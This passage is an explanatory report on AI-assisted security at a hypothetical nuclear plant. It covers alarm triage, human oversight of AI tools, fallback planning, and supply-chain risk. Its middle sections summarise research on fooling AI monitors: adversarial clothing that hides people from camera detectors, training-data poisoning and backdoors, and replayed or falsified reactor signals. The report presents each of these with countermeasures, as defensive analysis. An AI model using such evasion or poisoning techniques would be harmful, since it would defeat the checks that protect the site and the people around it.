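Staff also had little practice with real emergencies. Fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to police. Officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training, but the inspector general could not confirm this because there were no attendance logs.

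The school system responded with retraining and reminders. The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Changing the alert itself seems more reliable than asking people to remember a rule. If a cancelled alert opened with the word "cancelled" across the image, the principal would not have needed to notice a separate text.

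At a nuclear site, a broken handover could also stop a response that should continue. Suppose Ashmere's guards are driving to two alarms on neighbouring stretches of fence. The operator cancels one because a fox set it off, and the guards think the message covers both. To prevent this, each cancellation could carry the alarm's number and go to everyone who received the original alert, and the guards could read the number back.

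### Relief for overloaded staff

An operator who has 180 alarms and time to check 60 will make mistakes without AI too. AI tools can help overloaded operators considerably. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies by 8.1 percentage points while doctors were using it. In Norway, inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, but experienced doctors had no measurable gain.

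Similarly, in the 2020 airport experiment, good detectors helped screeners a great deal with targets they found difficult unaided, but only a little with targets they already spotted well. Ashmere would therefore probably gain most by using AI to support new operators and to deal with difficult images, such as those taken in fog.

Workload depends on management as well as software. Verma and Williams point out that AI can ease or add to the burden on nuclear workers. If Ashmere uses the 100 minutes it saves to let operators examine difficult alarms properly, security should improve. If it instead removes an operator from the shift, the others may be as busy as before, and fewer people will be available when the program fails.

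### When a human check works

The usual remedy for all these problems is to keep a human in the loop, which can mean several things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when needed, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. An operator who confirms all 180 labels is in the loop, while a security manager who reads a monthly report on the program is over it and can't stop a mistake as it happens.

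Human review works well when the reviewer can find errors independently. In the 2025 airport experiment, the detector alone caught 75% of the bombs, while screeners working with it caught at least 90%. The screeners looked at every bag, including those without a red frame, and knew how to recognise a bomb. If Ashmere's operators see only the 30 alarms that the program passes on, they cannot correct any mistakes it makes with the other 150.

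The benefit of a human check may also shrink as the software improves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images with a tool that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With simple "danger" or "safe" messages, students using the 70% tool were about 70% better than the tool alone at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, while those using the 90% tool were only 11% better. Only six students used the tool at each accuracy level, so these figures are rough.

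A check becomes a formality when the reviewer almost never has a reason to disagree. Suppose Ashmere's program labels every alarm correctly for months. The log would look the same whether an operator studied each video before agreeing or approved every label without opening a video.

Airports tell them apart by inserting stored images of weapons into X-ray images of real passengers' bags and checking whether the screener reports the weapons. Huegli and colleagues note that this technique, together with undercover tests, raises the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%. Ashmere could insert footage of staged climbs labeled "animal" and count how many the operators catch. This would also give operators some of the practice that the program took away.

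Explanations help less reliably. In Zhou's experiment, another version of the tool also showed how confident it was, labelling doubtful cases "warning" or "possible safe". When the tool was 90% reliable, students who saw these labels did worse than the tool alone. An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it. Baweja and colleagues want behaviour monitoring systems to show the specific behaviour that triggered an alert separately from the program's inferences.

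*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that reviewers are usually either experts in the work itself or people trained to detect AI failures. An experienced guard knows what a deer looks like on Ashmere's cameras but may not know that the program confuses deer with crawling people. Training should cover both the work and the AI's failures.

Huegli and colleagues recommend that every bag the detector flags go to a second search, regardless of the first screener's judgement. Staff would open the bag or test it for traces of explosives, and the first screener would still inspect the image for other weapons. Ashmere can't send a patrol to 150 cleared alarms a night, but it could have a second operator review a random sample of them without seeing the program's labels.

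Nuclear plants already commonly use two-step verification cards to prevent mistakes. In *AutoGraph* (2025), six graduate students used one while operating a simulated reactor. The researchers judged the card effective, but six students are too few to measure how much it helps. Cards and second reviewers also take time, which matters when guards have only a minute or two to spare.

### When the tool goes down

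A fallback is a plan for working without the tool. PNNL's checklists call for documented procedures for outages and uncertain results, and for regular exercises that keep human observation effective. The hardest part for Ashmere is capacity, because when the program fails on a windy night, operators who can assess 60 alarms face 180. The plant needs extra staff it can call in, or guards posted along the fence who can see what is moving.

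Someone must also notice the failure. A blank screen is obvious, but operators may mistake a frozen camera image for a quiet night. To test the system, a guard could walk up to a different stretch of fence each shift while the operator checks that the alarm arrives with the right label. The fallback plan should name the person who declares the program out of service, so operators don't spend ten minutes wondering whether to trust it.

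Rehearsals would show whether the plan is realistic. Ashmere could switch the program off for part of a shift, with extra guards on duty, and time how long operators take to assess staged intrusions. If they fall behind, the plant has to add staff or rely less on the program. After a real failure, an operator should review the alarms the program cleared in the hours before, because it may have been making mistakes before anyone noticed.

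## Can an attacker deceive an AI system that watches a site or a plant?

Ashmere's alarm program might label a climber "animal" by accident, but an attacker might also cause that mistake on purpose. The attacker could change what the camera films, tamper with the signals sent to the program, or corrupt the data it learns from.

Older equipment mostly follows rules that an engineer wrote. For example, a limit alarm on a tank sounds when the temperature passes 80 degrees. An attacker can defeat it by holding the reading at 79, but the engineers know this too and can add a second check. A learned detector relies on up to millions of internal numbers rather than a written rule. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the detector can tell pictures of people from pictures without them. The patterns it uses may simply have been common in the training pictures of people.

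Nobody can list in advance every image that such a program will get wrong. But an attacker who has a copy of it, or of a similar program, can use a computer to search for its errors. These errors can look absurd to a human. For example, the program may fail to report a person in plain view.

*Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a report for the Office of International Nuclear Security, gives the example of AI that controls access to a facility. An ordinary cyberattack might make the software fail, which staff would probably notice, but an attack on the AI itself might make it mistake an intruder for an employee and let them in.

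Four kinds of attack matter most here:

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What the defender would see |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input: an object or data made to cause a wrong answer | The scene in front of the sensor | A working camera and a program that reports nothing unusual |
| Data poisoning: corrupting the data from which a model learns | The training records or their labels | A model that may pass ordinary tests and fail in particular cases |
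| Replay: recording real signals and sending them again later | The connection that carries the signals | Genuine readings from the wrong time |
| False data injection: sending invented or altered readings | The same connection, usually with some knowledge of the plant | Wrong readings that may look plausible |

Some researchers count replay as a type of false data injection, but the difference matters to a defender. Replayed readings came from the plant, so each one looks right by itself.

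### Clothing that hides a person from the software

Some of the most worrying camera results come from *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which tested clothing with a computer-generated pattern. The researchers filmed people wearing it from 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, much as a surveillance camera would. A widely used detection program found people in ordinary clothes essentially every time, but found them only 8% to 36% of the time when they wore the pattern, depending on how they moved.

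The detectors' confidence fell as the wearer walked from 5 to 30 metres away, probably because the person filled less of the image. The pattern worked less well from some angles behind the wearer, where two of the five detectors tested still found the person nearly every time.

The tests used real cameras and real clothes, but the attackers had advantages they might lack at a real site. Huang and colleagues tested the pattern on the same program they had made it for, and their results for different movements come from only ten videos. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also assumes that the attacker knows the detector completely while making the pattern, and it displays the pattern on a flat screen to make the tests repeatable. A site that buys a commercial product should still assume that an attacker can study a copy of it.

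Patterns also tend to fail when the view changes. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built three-dimensional computer models of real scenes to test printed patches from many angles and distances. A patch that worked from the view it was designed for often failed outside a narrow range around that view. In seven scenes, their method's results on whether an attack worked matched photographs of real patches 99% of the time.

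They also tested a common shortcut, pasting the pattern digitally onto a photograph. The results agreed with those from real photographs 94% of the time, but for close, slanted views the shortcut could predict a high success rate when the real patch almost never worked. Studies that rely on pasted images may therefore exaggerate the danger to a camera that looks down at an angle.

Yuan and Zhang studied flat patches on objects, so their results don't rule out the clothing attack. A pattern that covers a whole garment is visible from more directions than a flat patch. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) points out that most earlier physical tests filmed people only from the front. In its own tests, people turned in circles, and the clothing was less effective from the side, where less of the pattern shows.

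A surveillance system can also follow people from one video frame to the next. In their review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that hiding somebody in one frame may achieve little if the system picks the person up again a moment later. Huang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four programs that follow people through a video. One that depends on the detector failed 89% of the time under attack, compared with 8% when the person wore ordinary clothing. The failure rate of another, which doesn't use the detector, rose only from 5% to 6%. But that kind of program has to be told whom to follow, so at a fence it would need another sensor to locate the intruder first.

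### Defending the cameras

Some defences try to detect the attack pattern itself. Huang and colleagues tested one on 525 real images of an older pattern and 525 of their own. It flagged 378 images of the older pattern but only one of theirs, because they had removed the sharp edges that it detects. In the *Adversarial Clothes* study, one set of clothing defeated several detectors that already included defences.

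Adversarial training adds examples of attacks to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Dela Cruz and colleagues say that this kind of general hardening can reduce a detector's obvious failures, but that many improvements disappear when the camera, the distance or the attacker's clothing changes. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), developers also have too few collections of attack images to compare defences properly, and much of the research ignores natural disturbances to the image.

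Fog and darkness can seriously impair detection even without an attacker. In one of Huang and colleagues' image sets, the detector missed people in ordinary clothes in 6% of the sunny images, 26% of the foggy ones and 31% of those taken on a clear night. A site that tests only attacks in good light would learn little about how its detector performs in fog or at night.

Adding a second type of sensor is more promising. A thermal camera records heat, so a printed pattern made for an ordinary camera may have no effect on it. The system can raise an alarm if only one of the two cameras shows a person. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend this comparison, but they also describe patches and clothing that evade both kinds of camera. A vibration sensor on the fence would be a more independent check, because it responds to climbing no matter what the climber wears. The benefit disappears if the site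 lets its video program dismiss the vibration alarms.

### When the training data is corrupt

Data poisoning happens earlier, while a model is learning. Suppose Ashmere retrains its alarm program every spring on the causes that operators entered in the log. Anybody who can alter those entries, at the plant or at a supplier, can alter what the program learns. Sample and Eggers warn that even genuine data can mislead a model if somebody changes the proportion of each kind of data. Their example is a model that stops detecting cracks in concrete.

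A backdoor is the hardest version to find, because the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger. Ashmere could keep recordings of staged intrusions on a separate computer and test the model on them after every update. This would expose a general decline in performance, but it would miss a backdoor unless one of the recordings contained the trigger. Keeping copies of earlier training data and models would help the plant recover, because a model that has learned the wrong pattern has little ability to correct itself.

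Sample and Eggers wrote in 2020 that researchers had demonstrated every attack on their list in academic settings, but that some were not practical in real operations. They rated none of the attacks above standard cyber risks. The experiments on plant signals below give no basis for revising that judgement for poisoning, because the researchers trained every detector on data they treated as clean.

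### Hiding a shutdown, or faking one

Software can also watch a plant's own readings for signs of tampering. The best-known example of such tampering is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) describes how Stuxnet played recorded normal readings to the monitoring system while the attack continued. The paper adds that such a replay is simple for an attacker because it requires no knowledge of how the plant works.

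Two studies from August 2025 used recorded data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls. In the first, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could spot a fake shutdown. They took data from the reactor running at power and replaced some signals with recordings of real shutdowns, so that operators would think the reactor had stopped.

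Their detector is a neural network trained on normal operation to predict the neutron count, a measure of the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. The software raises a flag if the reported count differs too much from the prediction for long enough. Whether the researchers falsified one, two or five signals, about 93% of the detector's second-by-second judgements were correct. It flagged about 81% of the falsified seconds and less than 1% of normal ones.

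The detector caught every attack once the false power level began to fall. Most of the seconds in the missing 19% came at the start of an attack, before the fake readings had moved away from the true ones. Dahm and colleagues argue that false data very close to the true values does little harm. This is reasonable for a reading used to make a decision, but a looped signal can match the true values for hours and then hide a sudden event.

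The second study tested the opposite deception, making a reactor that had shut down seem to be still running. Vasili and colleagues took data from a real emergency shutdown and, in one to six of the nine signals, replaced the readings with 20 seconds of steady operation repeated five times. Their neural network had learned to reproduce normal data, so a large error indicated that something was wrong. A second program then identified which signals were false.

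At the chosen setting, the network correctly classified 96% to 98% of the seconds in the attack recordings and wrongly flagged about 3% of those in normal data. The second program correctly identified at least 95% of the duration of each replayed signal. However, it compared the readings with those expected during a shutdown, so it required information about what the reactor was supposed to be doing. For roughly the first ten seconds, it also could not identify which signals were false.

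In both studies, the attacker did not tamper with three signals that showed whether each control rod was moving, so the software had accurate data to compare with the false readings. Dahm and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the AI. The results are encouraging for a plant that can keep a few signals out of an attacker's reach, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who controls every signal.

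The false alarm rates would also be a problem in continuous use. At one judgement a second, a rate of 0.8% would flag about 700 seconds a day, and a rate of 3% about 2,600. Many of these would probably merge into fewer alarms, but a control room would still need to reduce the number of alarms considerably to stay within its alarm limit.

### From the simulator to a real plant

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tested a wider range of attacks in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), using data from the laboratory's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL). METL circulates hot liquid sodium, as some advanced reactors would, but contains nothing radioactive. The researchers altered copies of 30 days of recordings from 214 sensors and control settings. They ran four detectors on 15 attack scenarios at five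 levels of severity, for a total of 300 experiments.

Each detector's score is how often it rated altered data as more suspicious than normal data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A method that looks for sudden changes averaged 0.785, while the other three averaged between 0.58 and 0.64. The score for replay across the detectors was 0.643, well below the Purdue results.

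These figures are only a rough guide. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 15 in some places and 12 in others. It also calls an attack with a score of 0.739 the most detectable, although another scored 0.903. And the measure averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that no control room could use.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) dealt with the threshold problem by fixing the false alarm rate in advance. The detectors made a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a rate of 0.1% allowed about three false alarms a day. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on recordings from a real sodium test loop, and altered both in the same ways.

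The table shows the share of altered readings flagged by the best detector of each type. Classical detectors use statistical methods, some of which industrial plants have relied on for decades.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 1% | 100% | 12% |
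| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 100% | 79% | 100% | 0% |
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real loop, the neural networks flagged at most 12% of the altered readings for each of the nine disturbances, while the classical detectors flagged all the altered readings for seven of the nine. A supplier's simulator results are therefore poor evidence of how a detector will perform at a plant, and a newer method is not necessarily better than an older one.

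The comparison is limited because each detector ran with one fixed set-up, and there were four classical detectors but only two neural ones, which gave the classical group more chances to produce the best result. The loop was also steady nearly all the time. Blakely expects neural networks to do better at plants that often start up, shut down or change power, because normal behaviour is harder to describe there. The Purdue networks had learned from such changes. None of Blakely's attacks adapted to the detector, so a skilled attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

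### Why replay passed in one test and failed in another

Every type of detector in Blakely's evaluation missed replay, while the Purdue software found nearly all of it. The likely reason is that the Purdue replay hid a change in the plant. The reactor was shutting down while the false signals showed steady power, so the true rod signals contradicted them. Blakely replaced steady readings with earlier steady readings when nothing in the plant had changed, so there was little to contradict the replay. That replay would have done little harm until someone used it to hide something else.

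A camera has the same weakness. If an attacker replaces the live video with old footage of a quiet fence, the footage matches the real scene until somebody climbs the fence, and the detector then misses the climber because it is still analysing the old footage. To find the replay earlier, the defender has to change something in the scene and check that the change appears in the video. A guard can make this change by walking up to the fence each shift.

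For plant signals, the equivalent is watermarking, in which the control system adds small, known variations to the process and checks that the readings respond. Dahm and colleagues cite earlier mathematical work showing that this makes replayed readings easier to detect but makes control less precise. An operator would have to decide how much disturbance to accept for the extra security.

Checking readings against physical laws is a further defense. The Purdue researchers wrote rules such as "a rod's position should change only when the rod is moving". When they falsified the neutron count alone, every reading that the network flagged also broke a rule linking the count to its rate of change. When they falsified the count and its rate of change consistently, none of the flagged readings broke that rule, and only about a quarter broke a different one. When they also falsified the rod positions,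 94% of the flagged readings broke the rule about rod movement, because the movement signals were still true.

Physical rules therefore work best when the attacker can't reach every related signal. They also need an engineer who knows the plant. Software that learned the usual relationships between sensors on its own did much worse on Blakely's real loop. It flagged at most 2% of the altered readings for eight of the nine disturbances.

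Using detectors that measure different things also helps. In Blakely's tests, a detector that looked for rapid change rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because healthy readings always vary a little. Detectors that checked the level of the reading found the same fault easily. Two products from different suppliers would provide less protection than they seem to if both looked only for rapid change.

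### Older systems can be deceived too

Supporters of AI can reply that attackers can deceive conventional monitoring too. Stuxnet deceived operators who relied on it, and mathematical work cited by Dahm and colleagues showed that a standard statistical detector can behave almost normally during a replay attack. AI should therefore be compared with the system it would replace, not with a perfect one.

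For plant signals, this is a good argument. Blakely also tested a simple limit alarm on the sodium loop. It never gave a false alarm, but for the typical disturbance it flagged only 11% of the altered readings at the most severe of four levels and none at the lower three. Adding a better detector beside such an alarm could catch more tampering if staff can handle the false alarms and the new connections are secure. For a plant that usually runs steadily, Blakely's results suggest trying a classical detector first.

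The argument is weaker for cameras, because the older system often includes a person who would recognise an intruder in a strangely patterned jacket. On a windy night, Ashmere's operators can properly assess only 60 of the 180 alarms, so without AI a climber's alarm has about one chance in three of proper attention. Suppose the program correctly passes on 95% of ordinary climbers, but only 8% to 36% of those in patterned clothing, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. If the operator studies every alarm that the program passes on, the chances look like this:

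| Intruder and conditions | Operator alone | Program first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, windy night | 33% | 95% |
| Patterned clothes, windy night | 33% | 8% to 36% |
| Patterned clothes, calm night with 60 alarms | Nearly 100% | 8% to 36% |

The detection rates for patterned clothes are rough. A program that analyses several seconds of video might do better, and a pattern made for one detector might not work at all on another. But the program helps most against an unprepared intruder, while nuclear plant operators have to plan for trained attackers who may have help from an insider.

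Ashmere could keep much of the benefit by having the program sort the alarms and letting it dismiss them only when the operators can't keep up. On calm nights, an operator would still see every alarm. But an attacker could wait for a storm, so the plant would also need more people on duty when one is forecast.

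## What do the connections, data and suppliers behind an AI system expose?

An attacker who can't fool a camera may still reach the system behind it. When Ashmere buys its alarm program, it also takes on new sensors, a network to carry their data, computers to store and analyse it, regular updates, and several outside firms that can see some of the site's information or change its software. Any of these can let an attacker in, even if the model is good at telling people from foxes.

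The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, held two workshops on these risks in 2025. In January, 23 experts from the nuclear industry, its suppliers, regulators, laboratories and universities discussed AI and supply chains. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) reports the results. In October, 20 technical experts discussed AI and networked devices, then reviewed their first conclusions with national regulators from four continents. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026) covers that meeting. Both reports combine the discussions with further research, and neither gives the number of participants who agreed with each conclusion, so they are informed opinion rather than a survey.

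### A site built as an island

Nuclear plants have traditionally kept their control systems apart from the internet and from their own office networks. Dudenhoeffer (2026), in *The Internet of Things and the Impact on Nuclear Facilities*, calls this the "island" concept. Devices on the island usually carry out commands without checking who sent them. This keeps the system fast and simple, but the plant then depends on keeping intruders off the network.

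Isolation has helped in at least one case. In 2019, spyware got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant but did not affect the separate systems that run the reactors, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. The Stuxnet worm, however, did get into an isolated system. Attackers can reach such systems through infected devices or stolen passwords.

An AI system that analyses the whole plant needs data from the island, so somebody has to connect the two. It may also need many more devices. Dudenhoeffer puts the number of digital devices at hundreds in an older plant and thousands in a modern one, and the October workshop report mentions tens of thousands as a possibility.

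### What each layer adds

The industrial internet of things is a network of sensors and machines that share data for analysis. Engineers usually divide it into four layers. Suppose Ashmere fits 400 vibration sensors to its fence and pumps.

The *perception layer* consists of the sensors. Somebody could tamper with or replace any of the 400 that Ashmere has added, many of which are outdoors. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) warns that some manufacturers write passwords directly into a device's software. An attacker who extracts the password from one sensor may be able to use it on every sensor of that model.

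The *network layer* carries the readings by cable or radio. It gives an attacker new routes into the site, and a wireless signal may reach beyond the fence. Blocking or delaying the readings, even without falsifying them, can leave the program running on old information about the plant.

The *processing layer* stores and analyses the data near the sensors, in the owner's data centre or in a supplier's cloud. Dudenhoeffer cites an energy company that recorded more than 1.8 billion sensor values a day. Storing the data together makes it easier to analyse, both for the plant and for anyone who steals it. The model is also worth stealing. El-Khatib and Madani describe how an attacker who can send a model enough queries can build a working copy and practise attacks on it elsewhere, or work out facts about its training data, such as when the reactor usually changes power.

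The *application layer* shows the results on a screen or phone and sometimes acts on them. An attacker who steals a manager's login can see whatever the manager can, and may also be able to send commands to the plant if the application has that ability.

A false reading in the first layer can pass through all the others. El-Khatib and Madani point out that it may reach several dashboards, predictions and automatic controls at once, and that investigators may later struggle to trace its source. Ashmere's engineers would see three screens agree and might not realise that all three relied on one bad sensor.

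### Following a model from its data to its updates

The firm that sells Ashmere its alarm program may have built only part of it. The program could use a base model from a second firm, video labelled by a third, and cloud services from a fourth. Ashmere can check something at each stage.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What Ashmere can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Somebody corrupts it, or it doesn't resemble the site | Who collected and labelled it, who could change it, and whether it includes fog, snow and night |
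| Vendor's model | It contains a hidden fault or a deliberate backdoor | Which base model it uses, and how it performs on recordings the vendor has never seen |
| Integration | The installer opens unnecessary routes or grants too much access | Every connection in and out, and whether the program works when cut off from the vendor |
| Updates | A new version brings a fault or malicious code | Who issued it, and whether it passes the same tests on a separate computer |

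None of these checks is complete. Vendors may know little about the training data of a base model they bought from somebody else. The October report cites research by the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that a small, fixed amount of poisoned data can affect a model, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee safety. Nuclear developers also have too little data from operating plants, so many train their models on artificial data, which may leave out the abnormal conditions an attacker would create.

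The January report concludes that testing has to make up for much of what buyers can't see inside a model. Buyers of conventional software rarely have enough information to trace every step it takes either, and the report recommends starting with existing checks for digital equipment. But an engineer can in principle trace a fault in ordinary code to a particular instruction, which isn't possible with a learned model.

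Ashmere could build the program itself, which would give it more control over the training data, especially if it used an open model. But it would need specialists to maintain the system for years, and it would probably still depend on the same few suppliers of base models and chips as everyone else. Case Lackner and Zarka give the example of Nvidia, which held between 70% and 90% of the AI chip market at the end of 2024.

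Bad parts were a problem in nuclear plants long before AI. A 1990 US government study found that more than 60% of the country's operating nuclear plants had, or were suspected of having, counterfeit or substandard parts. The January workshop advised checking suppliers as deeply as the system's importance justifies, and accepting that nobody can map the whole supply chain.

Ashmere also has to decide how quickly to install updates. Installing one immediately may introduce a fault, but testing each one for six months gives attackers that long to exploit the flaw it fixes. El-Khatib and Madani note that the problem grows with the number of vendors, because one may release a fix quickly while another waits for certification.

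### What buyers can demand

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It tells operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they still want AI, they should understand its risks, assign responsibility for it, test it away from live equipment and plan for its failure.

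The agencies advise buyers to use contracts to get information and control that vendors might not otherwise offer:

- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a product, and details of where its AI models run;
- a warning if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- limits on the vendor's use of the plant's data;
- the ability to run the product without a permanent internet connection, and to switch its AI features off.

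When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, Ashmere can check the bill of materials to see whether it has that component, but the bill doesn't show what the model has learned. The clause on data matters because a vendor could train a model on readings such as a pump's pressure. A single reading is of little interest a week later, but traces of the readings may remain in the model long after the plant has deleted the originals.

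The guidance is voluntary and covers every kind of critical infrastructure, so it has no requirements specific to nuclear sites. It includes no data on how well its measures work. CISA acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for industrial equipment. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

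### One model behind two layers

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several layers at once because they share a component. Suppose Ashmere uses AI on the cameras at its fence and at the entrance to its vital area, and each layer misses one intruder in ten. If the misses are independent, an intruder's chance of getting past both layers is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred. If both layers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes in both places, every intruder who gets past the first also gets past the second, so the chance of getting past both is still one in ten.

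Most real systems would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let p be the chance that each layer misses an intruder, and q the chance that a shared fault makes both of them miss. If their other misses are independent, then:

chance that both layers miss = q + (p − q)² / (1 − q)

For 1,000 intruders, with each layer missing 100 of them, the formula gives:

| Misses in each layer due to the shared fault | Intruders who get past both layers |
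|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | About 18 |
| 20 | About 27 |
| 50 | About 53 |
| 100 | 100 |

Even if the shared fault causes only a fifth of each layer's misses, nearly three times as many intruders get through. These figures are averages over all kinds of intruder, but an attacker who has discovered the shared fault will use it deliberately, so both layers could fail every time.

Buying from two vendors may not solve the problem. The January report warns that a buyer can change suppliers and still depend on the same firms further down the chain. Ashmere's two products could have different names and screens but the same base model. The plant can ask both vendors which model they use, and it can test both layers with the same staged intruders. If each layer misses 20 of 200 intruders, independent errors would produce about two joint misses, so a dozen would suggest a common cause.

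Updating the two layers a few weeks apart would also keep a bad update from disabling both at once. A better solution is to make one layer work without the model, for example by sending alarms from a vibration sensor straight to the operator.

### Old plants and new ones

Many plants would struggle to install a large sensor network. Dudenhoeffer notes that they may lack space in computer cabinets, cooling, cable routes or spare power. He also expects that a survey of a typical plant's computers would find Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014, and even older systems. Such machines may be safe enough while isolated from other networks, but connecting them to something new exposes flaws that nobody will fix.

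The October workshop concluded that adding AI and networked sensors to an old plant often creates greater security problems than including them in a new design. But keeping networked devices out of an old plant may be difficult. When an old component fails, the replacement may come with built-in networking that the maker hasn't clearly labelled and the plant can't switch off, so staff may have to physically remove the networking hardware. Other connected devices also enter the plant, including break-room appliances and medical devices that employees can't take off at the gate.

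A new nuclear plant's design can be decades old. The fourth reactor at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates began commercial operation in 2024, but work on its design started in 1992. Digital equipment chosen early may be out of date by the time a plant opens, and its manufacturer may have gone out of business. Small modular reactors, which are newer and more compact, give designers a chance to plan the connections properly. They also tend to be more automated, and some may allow remote operation, which could give attackers more targets.

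### More organisations holding the data

Thieves can steal a well-protected site's information by attacking one of its partners instead. The US government has encouraged its national laboratories, some of which maintain the country's nuclear weapons, to work with leading AI companies. Los Alamos, for instance, runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that such projects spread sensitive data among organisations with uneven security, and that every new partner or cloud link gives attackers another way in.

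Classified weapons systems remain on isolated networks, so the main concern is the less restricted computers around them, where researchers prepare data and train models. CSIS adds that spies trying to steal only a company's AI secrets could appear to be scouting nuclear systems and provoke a much stronger response than they expected. The risk of such a response might deter some spies, but the misunderstanding could also turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis.

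The evidence for this is indirect, because CSIS cites Chinese-linked hackers who used stolen access keys and cloud accounts against other targets, not a breach of one of these partnerships. The partnerships also benefit the laboratories, including by giving them AI that may help detect intrusions. But a similar exposure at power plants is worrying, because a vendor that serves ten plants may hold camera footage from all of them, and someone who steals it could learn the blind spots of all ten.

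### What isolation costs

Ashmere could run its model on its own computers with no outside connection. Video would stay on site, and an internet outage wouldn't affect the alarms. But the plant would have to buy the equipment, employ people to maintain it and manage without remote help from the vendor. Staff would also have to carry updates in by hand, which takes time and creates another way for malicious software to get in.

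A one-way link, or data diode, lets data out of a protected network but physically prevents anything from coming back. Nuclear sites already use them to send data from more important systems to less important ones. CISA recommends the same principle for AI, so that the plant sends selected data out and the AI system never gets standing access to the plant.

This works well for pump maintenance. A program on the office network can predict that a bearing will fail next month, and an engineer can arrange the repair without the program sending anything back. It works less well for fence alarms, because the operator needs the program's label within seconds. Ashmere could display the labels on a separate screen outside the protected network, but operators would then have to compare two screens during a busy shift.

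A one-way link also does not keep information secret, because somebody else then holds whatever the plant sends out. Ashmere could reduce the exposure by analysing video close to the cameras and sending out only short messages such as "movement, camera 12", but it would then have more computers to protect around the edge of the site.

Some security specialists would rely less on isolation and make every user and device prove its identity for every request, an approach known as zero trust. Dudenhoeffer reports that researchers at Sandia found three of its seven basic principles essentially impossible to apply to control systems in current nuclear plants, because the extra checks could slow the controls and create new ways for them to fail.

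Whether a connection is worth having depends on what the plant gains from it. According to Dudenhoeffer, operation and maintenance account for 40% to 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and a day without production costs one to two million dollars. A maintenance program that prevented one lost day a year could pay for a one-way link. El-Khatib and Madani are more sceptical, arguing that plants already have reliable monitoring with plenty of backup, so extra sensors may add little. Participants in the October workshop wanted operators to count the cost of security from the start, which would make some of these projects much less attractive.

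Ashmere has a strong case for analysing its camera footage on site. The plant could probably process 60 video feeds on its own computers, and a cloud service would give outsiders a detailed view of its defences. The case is weaker for pump data, which is less sensitive and offers larger potential savings.

### Planning for a breach

The October report recommends that highly digital facilities put reliability and resilience ahead of "the unrealistic goal of preventing every attack". Its reasons are that connected devices keep multiplying, attackers have AI too, and opaque models may contain flaws that no test will find. Reliability here means designing a plant so that its digital systems can't disable its basic safety functions, for example by using cooling that works without pumps or computers. Resilience means returning to safe, stable operation soon after an incident.

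The January workshop's report takes a similar view of suppliers, advising operators to assume that a malicious component will get in one day and to prepare so that it doesn't lead to unacceptable consequences. Ashmere would need not only copies of earlier models but also the equipment to run one and a way to disconnect the vendor without losing the alarms.

Recovery can be slow when a business relies heavily on connected systems. A cyberattack in September 2025 stopped production at three Jaguar Land Rover factories in Britain for more than a month, and the carmaker spent £196 million on response and recovery. Dudenhoeffer uses the case to warn nuclear operators about growing complexity, but the case doesn't show how much of the delay was due to networked machinery rather than ordinary business computers.

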